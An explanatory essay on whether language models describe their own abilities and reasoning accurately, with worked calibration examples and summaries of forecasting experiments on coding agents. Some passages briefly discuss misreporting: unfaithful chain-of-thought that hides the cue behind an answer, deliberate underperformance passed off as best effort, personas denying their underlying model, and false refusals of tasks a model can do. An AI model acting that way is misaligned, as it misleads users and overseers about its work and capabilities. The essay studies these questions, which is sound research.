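# Do language models describe their own abilities and reasoning accurately?

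## What capability questions ask, and what a faithful answer would be

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns from hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens of books, web pages and code. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training adapts the base model to conversation by training it to imitate example dialogues and then to produce more of the kinds of reply that human raters prefer.

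Many assistants write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose legs measure 5 cm and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter typically writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. Assistants can also act. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code that assembles the prompt, calls external tools, tracks the state of the work and loops until the task is complete.

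People routinely ask language models whether they can open a file, whether they can handle a job, or how they arrived at a figure. A capability claim is a model's statement about what it can or cannot do, or about what it has done. The model's exhibited capability is what it achieves when someone runs it on the task under stated conditions. The claim–performance gap is the difference between the two. A model may overstate its ability by offering a translation it cannot produce, or understate it by declining one it would have done well.

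### Three kinds of question

Access questions concern the tools, files, images and memory of earlier conversations available to the model. The answer depends mostly on the harness. The same network can read a scanned invoice in one product and not in another, so "can you search the web?" can be answered only for a model in a particular installation. Fixed lists of things that models cannot do therefore become outdated. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang et al., 2024) describes a benchmark called HoneSet, one of whose items asks for the current most-watched films on Netflix. The benchmark classes the request as beyond a model's reach because it needs an outside service, and a model gets credit for declining. An assistant with a search tool can answer it, so the same refusal from that assistant would be a false capability claim.

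Success questions are about whether a model will complete a task. A useful answer is a probability, and it matters when the model gives it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish an estimate made before any attempt, here called an advance forecast, from the confidence a model reports once it has an answer. A model that reasons at length in private can solve a short task before it forecasts anything, so Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero on their single-step coding tasks. The forecast must also concern the same conditions as the attempt. In their longer tasks, the model could make up to 70 tool calls and was asked whether it would succeed within that limit. Prompts, tools and the number of attempts all affect what a model achieves, and evaluators use the term elicitation for getting these right. A forecast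 may look too high only because the test elicited less than the model can do.

Account questions are about what the model did and how. Part of the answer concerns actions, such as which files the agent opened and whether it ran the tests, and can be checked against a log. The rest concerns what happened inside the network between question and answer, which no log records in readable form. An ordinary reply can answer all three kinds of question at once. In saying "I've checked the spreadsheet and the total is right", the model implies that it could open the file, reports that it did some checking, and assures the user that the result is correct. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true.

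### Where the answers come from

A network can produce a fluent answer to any of these questions without drawing on any information about itself. Some of the material comes from pretraining text about other models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) uses the term "capabilities confusion" for cases where a model claims another model's abilities, and also describes cases where a model gets its own name or maker wrong. *STEMMA* (2026) found that when adversarial prompts led models to name the wrong developer, most named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, presumably because the web is full of text about those companies' assistants. Newer models are better at identifying themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, although none gave its exact model name. But naming the right family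 is little evidence that a model can describe its abilities accurately, because its pretraining text dates from before it existed and cannot contain its own test results.

Post-training gives a model a way of describing itself. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the origin of stock denials of consciousness in two families of models whose developers have released intermediate versions and training data. The denials were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small set of example dialogues used afterwards. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks each speaker's turn, the tuned models largely went back to describing themselves as the base model had. The models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the study looked at claims about consciousness, not ability. But capability claims could be learned the same way. A developer who includes many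 dialogues with the line "I can't browse the internet" will get a model that produces the line whether or not it has a browser. Anthropic accepts in the constitution for its Claude models that it "inevitably shapes" their self-perception.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that a base model learns to simulate the many speakers in its training text, and that post-training builds the assistant from fragments of them. If so, an assistant may understate or overstate its skills partly because people in that text did the same when describing their own.

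The prompt is the most dependable source for access questions. Developers can use a system message, which the model receives before the user's first line, to list the model's available tools, its name and the date its training data ends. They can also use it to tell the model to conceal information. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, describes a developer who builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to deflect questions about the underlying model. In the reply that OpenAI marks as compliant, the bot says that it is not sure and that it is just a bot named Fred.

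That leaves information about the model's own state, which most people imagine they are getting. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires such a report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is right, but it may be right only because it learned the sentence in training. Lindsey also requires the internal state to influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written.

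That last requirement is contested. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only a suitable causal link between the state and the report. Their example is a model that infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that this definition includes cases where an outsider could reach the same conclusion by the same method. It reserves the word introspection for processes more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The looser standard may be enough for someone who only wants a correct answer. The stricter one matters to anyone who wants the model's report to add to what outsiders can already find out. A related idea is self-specific knowledge, which is knowledge of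 how a model differs from other AI assistants.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model forecasts its chance of solving six tasks and then attempts them.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | solved |
| B | 0.9 | solved |
| C | 0.9 | failed |
| D | 0.6 | solved |
| E | 0.6 | failed |
| F | 0.6 | failed |

Barkan and colleagues measure overconfidence as the average forecast minus the actual success rate. If a model's forecasts average 0.75 and it solves half the tasks, its overconfidence is 0.25, or 25 percentage points. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports similar gaps, of 13 to 38 points, for three models on one set of command-line tasks.

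Calibration is a finer requirement. Li and colleagues define a model as calibrated if, for every probability p, a share p of the answers to which it assigns that probability are correct. Here the model solved two of the three tasks it rated at 0.9, and one of the three it rated at 0.6. The errors are 0.9 − 0.67 = 0.23 and 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27. Weighting each by its share of the tasks gives an expected calibration error of 0.25. Six tasks are far too few to judge a model, and with real data the result also depends on how the evaluator groups the forecasts. Another common score, the Brier score, averages the squared differences between each forecast and its outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It is 0.285 here, and lower is better.

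Discrimination is the ability to tell tasks the model will solve from tasks it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the model solves tasks A, B and D and fails C, E and F, there are nine pairs to compare. A and B each have a higher forecast than E and F and the same forecast as C, which gives 2.5 points apiece. D has a lower forecast than C and the same forecast as E and F, which gives 1 point. The total is 6 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.67.

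The measures can come apart completely, as other forecasts for the same six outcomes show.

| Forecasts for A, B, C, D, E, F | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.285 | 0.67 |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

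Subtracting 0.25 from every forecast removes the overconfidence but doesn't change the AUROC. A model that always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its forecasts are useless for choosing between tasks. In the last row, overconfidence is zero because large errors in opposite directions cancel, even though the forecasts are worse than guessing.

How much the error matters depends on the decision. Barkan and colleagues use a payoff in which each success gains a dollar and each failure loses one. Suppose a model accepts any task it gives more than a 0.5 chance of success. With the original forecasts, it accepts all six tasks and breaks even. It accepts only A, B and C with the lowered forecasts and gains a dollar, although its ranking of the tasks has not improved.

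### When an explanation is faithful

A forecast can be checked against the outcome, but an explanation is harder to check because it is a claim about causes. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds right. *SIFT* (2026) formalises faithfulness as a yes-or-no variable for whether the computation described in the chain of thought produced the answer, or the answer depended on something the text omits. Nobody can observe this variable directly, so researchers approximate it, for instance by planting a decisive cue in the prompt and looking for cases where the reasoning never mentions it.

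Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions, which a small sum can illustrate. A model adding 48 and 27 might write "8 + 7 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; 4 + 2 + 1 = 7; the answer is 75." Causal relevance means that the written steps affect the answer. If someone changes "carry 1" to "carry nothing" and the model still answers 75, that step had no effect. Causal dependence means that the answer comes from these steps and not from, say, a note earlier in the prompt that gives the total. Completeness means that the text includes every critical cause of the answer, though it can be a correct simplified account and need not list every operation in the network. Soundness means that the steps are good reasoning by the standards of the subject.

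Barez and colleagues count soundness among their jointly necessary conditions, but they also say it is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly. It is better to keep soundness separate, because an accurate report of a bad method is still faithful, and anyone trying to fix the method will want that report.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An evaluator can run this test without examining the network's internals. But it is a weaker standard, because an explanation might help with prediction and still leave out a cause that did not vary among the inputs tested.

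An explanation can describe what caused an answer, or it can be part of the cause. In a summary of their paper, Mayne and colleagues call the first explanatory faithfulness and the second causal faithfulness. If a model outputs 75 and then explains itself, the explanation came too late to cause the answer, but it may describe the cause correctly. If the model writes out its steps first, it may need that text to reach its answer. An evaluator can check by changing "15" to "14" in the text and letting the model continue. If the answer becomes 74, the model was using what it had written. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that edits to the reasoning test how the model decides, given the text so far, whereas a later explanation comes from a separate run of the network with the answer already fixed. Results about the reasoning therefore don't carry over to later explanations, or the reverse.

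Written reasoning can mislead even when the answer depends on it. Suppose the prompt mentions that a colleague got 75, and the model writes steps chosen to reach 75. Editing a step might well change the answer, but the colleague's figure determined the steps and appears nowhere in them. A similar problem can arise in the triangle example. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the prompt saying that the three sides sum to 32 cm, which a model may copy into its last step without saying where it came from.

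Mayne and colleagues expect that as models do more reasoning in a single pass through the network, without intermediate text, their explanations will less often help produce the answer, and evaluators will have to judge them purely as descriptions. Many papers already assume that these descriptions are accurate. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and estimate that 21.7% base a central method or safety claim on the text reflecting what the model computed.

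### True claims with false reasons

A claim can be true or false whether or not the reason behind it is faithful. Suppose a user asks a model for 48 + 27, then asks whether the answer is right and how the model worked it out. In every case below, the model replies that the answer is right.

| | Faithful reason | Unfaithful reason |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | The model answers 75. It reports adding the units, carrying 1 and adding the tens, and the network did compute the sum that way. | The model answers 75. It reports adding and carrying, but the network copied 75 from a note in the prompt. |
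| **False claim** | The model answers 65. It reports writing down the 5 from 15 and then adding 4 and 2, and the network did drop the carry. | The model answers 65. It reports adding and carrying, but the network copied 65 from a mistaken note. |

An evaluator who checks only whether the answer was right gives both models in the top row full marks. A model's claim can be true even if its account of how it got the answer is false, because the right result is enough to establish the claim but doesn't show which process produced it. A model could reach 75 by copying it, recalling the sum, or combining a rough estimate with a rule for the last digit. The mismatch can also occur without a planted note. Researchers who traced a model's internal computation found that the model described schoolbook carrying for a sum it had done differently.

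Without the note, the model that copied 75 may fail on the next sum, even though its account gave reason to expect success. The model that dropped the carry gave a wrong answer, but a reader can use its account to find the missing 1 and to predict its other answers. It will get 21 + 34 right, which needs no carry, and will answer 84 instead of 94 to 56 + 38. When someone is deciding whether to rely on a system beyond the cases already checked, a wrong answer with a faithful reason can therefore be more useful than a right answer with an invented one.

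### Errors and misrepresentations

The same false claim can be an honest error or a misrepresentation, depending on whether it reflects the best information the network had. In the earlier example, the model answers 65 and affirms that answer. This is an honest error if nothing in the network marks 65 as wrong. But if the network has computed 75, and an instruction or a habit from training leads it to output 65 and affirm it anyway, the claim is a misrepresentation.

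Li and colleagues divide honesty along similar lines, into self-knowledge (recognising what one knows and does not know) and self-expression (conveying it faithfully). An honest error of the kind described above is a failure of self-knowledge. Failures of self-expression are more varied. Models sometimes hold a fact but fail to produce it because the question is worded slightly differently, and it would be odd to call that deceit. A failure is misrepresentation only if the statement departs from the available information because of an instruction or an incentive.

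Developers' published rules make roughly the same distinction. Anthropic wants Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and exempts role-play and persuasive essays, where both sides know that the words are not first-person claims. It also forbids Claude to give deliberately poor work while implying that it is the best it can do. OpenAI's rules cover withholding information as well as making false statements, and ask its models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". The two companies differ on products that present a model under another name. OpenAI lets a persona such as Fred claim not to know what model it runs on if the developer tells it to. Anthropic lets a persona built on Claude decline to confirm that it is Claude, but never directly deny it. A user who asks both the same question may therefore get different answers because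 of company policy, regardless of what either model has learned about itself. Both sets of rules are also targets rather than findings about how models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a framework for how models should behave.

An evaluator needs more than the model's reply to tell an error from a misrepresentation. The evaluator can keep the task fixed, vary the model's incentives or instructions, and check whether the claim changes, or look inside the network for information that contradicts what the model wrote. Mayne and colleagues consider it an open question whether explanations that are faithful when a model has no reason to misreport stay faithful when it has one. Without either kind of evidence, an evaluator can say that a claim is false but not whether it is an error or a misrepresentation.

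## Experiments that ask for a forecast and then run the task

The simplest way to check a model's claim about its abilities is to ask it to forecast how well it will do on a task, run the task, and compare the forecast with the result. Early experiments used trivia and other short questions. More recent ones use programming jobs and agents that work for minutes or hours, so researchers can also test whether forecasts improve as the work proceeds and whether models make sensible decisions based on their forecasts.

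### Early results on short questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. One of their measures, P(True), is taken after the model has answered a question. A new prompt shows the model its answer with two options, (A) true and (B) false, and P(True) is the probability it gives to option A. The largest model's scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well when the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, its scores were mostly close to 50% and were poorly calibrated.

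The other measure, P(IK), for "I know", is closer to a forecast because it is produced before any answer. The models had no built-in way to produce it, so the researchers added an extra output to the network and trained it on trivia questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the output to predict the share that were correct. The choice of training questions strongly affected how well the largest model's P(IK) worked on other material.

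| Questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on every type except maths word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models can learn to predict what they know, that larger models do it better, and that the skill only partly transfers to new kinds of question. On unfamiliar material, models trained on trivia could often still rank questions by how likely they were to answer them correctly, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly too low. Self-evaluation also improved faster with model size than the answers did, which fit the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. These encouraging results have not held up well for agents.

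A user also doesn't get these numbers by asking the model, because P(True) comes from the network's output probabilities and P(IK) requires special training. The researchers tried training a model to state its confidence as a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments and dropped the idea.

### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues asked models to state their chance of success as a percentage, without training them to do so. Their first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python problems, and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They showed the model each problem, told it not to solve the problem yet, and warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake. They then asked how likely it was to get the problem right in a single attempt. In a separate run, the model wrote the function.

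Every model overestimated how many problems it would solve, despite the warning. Most could tell the problems they could solve from those they couldn't better than chance. Barkan and colleagues measured general capability by averaging scores on four benchmarks, including BigCodeBench, and found that it made less difference than one might expect.

| Family | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | In every model, with no trend as capability rises | No trend; several models above most of the Claude models |
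| GPT | In every model, with no trend as capability rises | No trend; several models above most of the Claude models |
| Claude | In every model, but smaller in each more capable one | Mostly lower than several Llama and GPT models, but tending to rise with capability |

The Claude models' average forecasts were getting closer to their success rates, but several models from other families were still better at predicting which problems they would fail.

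Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in this experiment and their next one, so that no model could solve a problem before forecasting. The results therefore apply only to these models without hidden reasoning, and a model that can reason before it forecasts might do better or worse.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, the model plays a software contractor and receives nine offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench problem. For each offer, it states its chance of success and then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it earns a dollar for a correct solution and loses a dollar for an incorrect one. Earlier offers, submissions and results stay in the prompt, and the instructions describe failing on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

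To control the odds, Barkan and colleagues collected 271 problems that every tested model had solved and 193 that every one had failed. They adjusted this set slightly for two models that came out later. Each of the nine contracts could be solvable or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences. They used all 512 and filled each place with a random problem of the right type, so half the contracts were solvable overall. A model that accepts every contract therefore makes nothing on average, the same as one that declines them all. A perfect forecaster would accept only the solvable half and average 50 cents per contract offered.

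A model that puts its chance of success at p expects each accepted contract to bring in

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1).

With a forecast of 0.8, the expected profit is 60 cents a contract, or $5.40 for all nine. If the true rate is 0.5, the expected profit is zero. The model's forecast was too high, but its decision to accept followed sensibly from it, because an 80% chance of winning at even odds is a good bet. Someone who saw only the disappointing profit might conclude that the model was reckless or bad at arithmetic, and try to fix that instead of the forecast.

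Barkan and colleagues checked whether the models really did decide this way. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time, and looked for a cut-off in each group such that the model accepted contracts with forecasts above it and declined the rest. A cut-off predicted nearly all the decisions. It need not be 0.5, because a cautious decision-maker may dislike losing a dollar more than it likes gaining one. If u(w) is the value the model places on having w dollars, then at the cut-off p accepting and declining are equally good:

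p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no money yet has a cut-off of 0.7. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.33. Losing a dollar is then more than twice as bad as gaining one is good. If the model forecasts a success rate of 0.8, the contract's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 × 2.33 = 0.33, so the model should accept. At the true rate of 0.5, the expected utility is 0.5 − 0.5 × 2.33 = −0.67, so the model does worse than break even by its own standards, even though it followed its rule. All the tested models were risk averse to some degree.

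The models differed a good deal in how they responded to feedback about their failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. A small change in a forecast can reverse a decision when it crosses the cut-off, as a fall from 0.74 to 0.68 would with a cut-off of 0.7. Sonnet 3.5 profited because its existing ranking of problems was better than chance, so the contracts it stopped accepting included more failures than successes. Its ability to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet. No model's average forecast fell to 50%, even after feedback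 that it had failed about half the time.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this. The model writes its percentage just before its decision, on the same line, so the decision may agree with the number partly because the number is already written. The design also ensures that every model can solve the same contracts, so a model would need only a good sense of which problems are hard for language models in general to make money.

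### Confidence during a task

A task description leaves out much of what makes a task hard, so a model's forecasts might improve once it has started working. Barkan and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that the model has to fix in a code repository. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models estimated their chance of success after every tool call and again after submitting. Four of the runs used models with reasoning switched on, since a model can't finish one of these tasks by reasoning alone before it opens the repository.

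Most models' forecasts did not improve with familiarity, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first helped to separate those tasks from the ones they would fail, but it then gradually rose on the latter too. Most OpenAI models' AUROC improved as they worked. Reasoning models were no better than the others, and in some cases worse.

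Confidence can also fall during a task without becoming more useful. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks that often require changes to several files. They gave the partial record of each attempt to a second agent built on the same model and asked it to estimate the chance that the attempt would succeed.

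| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, although its average estimate moved toward its actual success rate before ending too low. At the 75% mark, its estimates separated successes from failures about as well as a coin toss (AUROC 0.52), as did GPT-5.2-Codex's (0.53). Only Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64, and its estimates were still 45 points too high.

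The two studies may have found drift in opposite directions because they differed in which agent made the forecast. In Barkan's experiment, the model doing the task forecast its own success partway through its conversation. In Kaddour's, a fresh agent read another agent's unfinished work, and unfinished work tends to look bad. This is only a guess, since the models and tasks also differed.

Results on browsing tasks are similar. *Last Step Matters* (2026) collected confidence from one Qwen model in three ways: alongside each tool call, inside the reply before the call, and through a separate question afterwards. With all three methods, confidence was a poor predictor of eventual failure until near the end of the task. On the paper's long tasks, average confidence halfway through was 77%, while the success rate was 31%.

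A model's confidence can have a good AUROC because it reflects how hard each task is, even if it barely reflects how a particular attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) had a small Qwen model attempt each of a set of simulated household tasks many times. Before any training in forecasting, the model's confidence in the first few steps had an AUROC of about 0.83 for telling easy tasks from hard ones, but at most 0.61 for telling good attempts from bad attempts at the same task. Over whole attempts, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the stated confidence did.

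### Before the work and after it

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before any work began and after the patch was finished. The agent making the early estimate could read the repository but not run or change anything. The agent making the later estimate could also read the finished patch. In a third version, the agent had the same information as the one making the later estimate but was prompted to look for bugs before giving a number. Each cell below gives the overconfidence in percentage points, then the AUROC.

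| Estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 35; 0.62 | 77; 0.53 | 37; 0.64 |
| After, ordinary review | 39; 0.58 | 55; 0.51 | 34; 0.55 |
| After, told to find bugs | 26; 0.55 | 40; 0.57 | 20; 0.64 |

In the paper, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time. Its estimates before the work averaged 99%, too high to distinguish one task from another. After reading the patch, it still predicted 77%.

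For all three models, the advance estimate ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary review did, but the differences are within the noise for 100 tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, for instance, the 95% intervals run from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The reviewer had strictly more information, yet there is no sign of the clear advantage one would expect. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what made the task difficult. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. The advance estimate was 45%, because the agent lacked the exact name the browser engine used for the setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave it an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

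Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration for every model, at about twice the cost per task. In one example, a one-line fix to a library catalogue failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% because a later function would still leave out the new field.

Part of the improvement may come from lowering every estimate by the same amount, which improves calibration when most patches fail but adds no information about which ones work. This seems to explain all of the improvement for GPT-5.2-Codex, since the bug hunt lowered its estimates by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary reviews reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. The other two models lowered their estimates more on bad patches than on good ones (18 points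 versus 5 for Gemini, 16 versus 8 for Claude), which suggests that the bug hunt found real faults. However, neither difference is statistically significant, because the sample has so few successes.

Forecasting each model's average success rate for every task would have been more accurate than any of these estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex solves 35% of such tasks, so a constant forecast of 35% would have a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, compared with 0.31 for the model's best estimates. The constant would score 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, whose own best scores were 0.51 and 0.26. So a user with a modest record of past results is better off relying on it than asking the agent. If the user won a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, GPT-5.2-Codex's average advance estimate of 70% would imply an average gain of 40 cents per task, while its actual success rate would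 produce an average loss of 30 cents.

### Newer models

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and models have since become far more capable. *Blind Spots* collected forecasts for command-line tasks from GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and from two small models that can run on a laptop. It measured success more carefully than the earlier experiments by having each model attempt each task up to 32 times, so the forecast could be compared with a success rate rather than a single run that might have been lucky or unlucky.

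GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, with forecasts 13 points above its actual success rate on one benchmark and 15 points above on a harder one. The two small models' forecasts were too high by 22 and 38 points on the first benchmark, and by 24 and 41 on the second. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) used the most capable models tested so far, but asked for their forecasts only after the work was finished. It gave fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, engineering jobs such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models could test their work on the cases provided, but hidden cases determined the final score. Each model then read the log of its own run and forecast that score.

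All fourteen models forecast too high, by 13 to 40 points and by 21 on average. They gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, but the ranges did so in only 55% of runs, and in nearly all the others the score fell below the range. Knowing more about how the work had gone did not help much. Scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, but the models expected a drop of only 5.5, although the prompt had drawn their attention to the difference. In about half the runs, the models named the risk that the work would not generalise, but those forecasts were just as far off as the rest.

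The models' estimates did contain some information. When Cole and colleagues used them to choose among eight attempts at the same task, they got 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. As in the earlier experiments, the models were better at ranking results than at estimating how good they were. But the models made these estimates after the attempts, and the scores were continuous, so the 21 points cannot be compared directly with the gaps in advance forecasts of pass or fail.

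### Comparisons with people

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* describes data from the psychologists Moore and Healy in which people, too, overestimated their success on hard tasks, but underestimated it on easy ones. A simple explanation is that people who are unsure how they will do guess somewhere in the middle. A forecaster that always predicts a 70% success rate, for example, is 20 points too low on a test where its true rate is 90% and 48 points too high on one where its true rate is 22%.

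*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in language models, with overconfidence rising as questions got harder, and attributed part of the overall overconfidence to the difficulty of the test. Difficulty may also explain some of the overconfidence in the results above, because researchers prefer hard benchmarks, as easy ones no longer distinguish between models. If a model succeeds on 22% of tasks, its forecast can be up to 78 points too high but at most 22 points too low. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the overconfidence, since GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the tasks on the easier benchmark and its forecast was still 13 points too high.

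How models compare with people on the same questions depends on the measure. According to Barkan and colleagues, an experiment by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures found that models' confidence was about as accurate as people's, or more so. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns against assuming that models' stated confidence behaves like a person's, and Barkan and colleagues cite it for the finding that models adjust their confidence less to difficulty than people do. Nobody has collected human forecasts for the long coding tasks, and having programmers predict and then attempt hundreds of them would be very expensive. The average programmer might also be the wrong comparison, since a small minority of people are well calibrated and one would want to consult them.

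Language models overestimate how long their own work will take, whereas the human tendency is to underestimate it, which is known as the planning fallacy. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent models how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs with no time limit.

| Model | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median actual time |
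|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |

Models can overestimate both their chance of success and the time they will need, so the overconfidence in the other experiments does not reflect optimism about every aspect of their work. One possible reason they overestimate the time is that most of their training text about how long such work takes describes people doing it, though the experiment did not test this.

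### Where a forecast comes from

Comparing a model's forecasts with its results shows how accurate the forecasts are, but several different processes could produce the same forecasts. The model might assess its own abilities, estimate how hard the task would be for any AI assistant, or give a high percentage by default because its training rewarded a confident tone.

A low forecast is also ambiguous, because an agent may report low confidence when the task is difficult or when the request is vague (Matsnev, 2026, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*). If someone asks for "a shirt" without giving a size or colour, the agent should ask which ones, but a single percentage does not show that a question is needed. Matsnev had agents report two numbers, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request was. On a set of household tasks, half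 of them deliberately vague, this made the agents considerably better at knowing when to ask.

The wording of the question also affects how accurate the forecast is. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked models to rate a task in several ways and compared each rating with their results. Ratings of how much effort the task would take predicted success better than ratings of confidence, and were less optimistic. A model can therefore give badly calibrated confidence ratings and still have useful information about the task that a different question could bring out.

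Researchers can learn more about what a model's claim is based on by removing information and asking again. In a further experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long a finished task had taken. With the full record available, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues to the time, the factor rose to 5.4, and for the other two models it reached about 2.6. The accurate answers had come largely from reading the record, which anyone else could have done, rather than from a good sense of time.

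The basic experiment has no such second condition. On one task in *Blind Spots*, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. GLM-5.2's forecast may have reflected its own abilities, while Qwen3.5-9B's did not. Or perhaps both forecasts reflected what AI assistants can usually do, and only GLM-5.2 happened to be capable of the task.

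## Comparisons that test whether a self-description is about that model

Language models learn from similar text, so a forecast based on what is generally hard for AI assistants will often fit the model that makes it. Suppose a model predicts that it will score 90% in geography, 70% in law and 40% in algebra, and it then scores 85%, 65% and 45%. The forecast is close, but if another model scores 88%, 66% and 41% on the same questions, it fits that model better. To show that a model has knowledge specific to itself, a researcher has to show that its forecast fits its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, or that another model with the same evidence could not have made the forecast.

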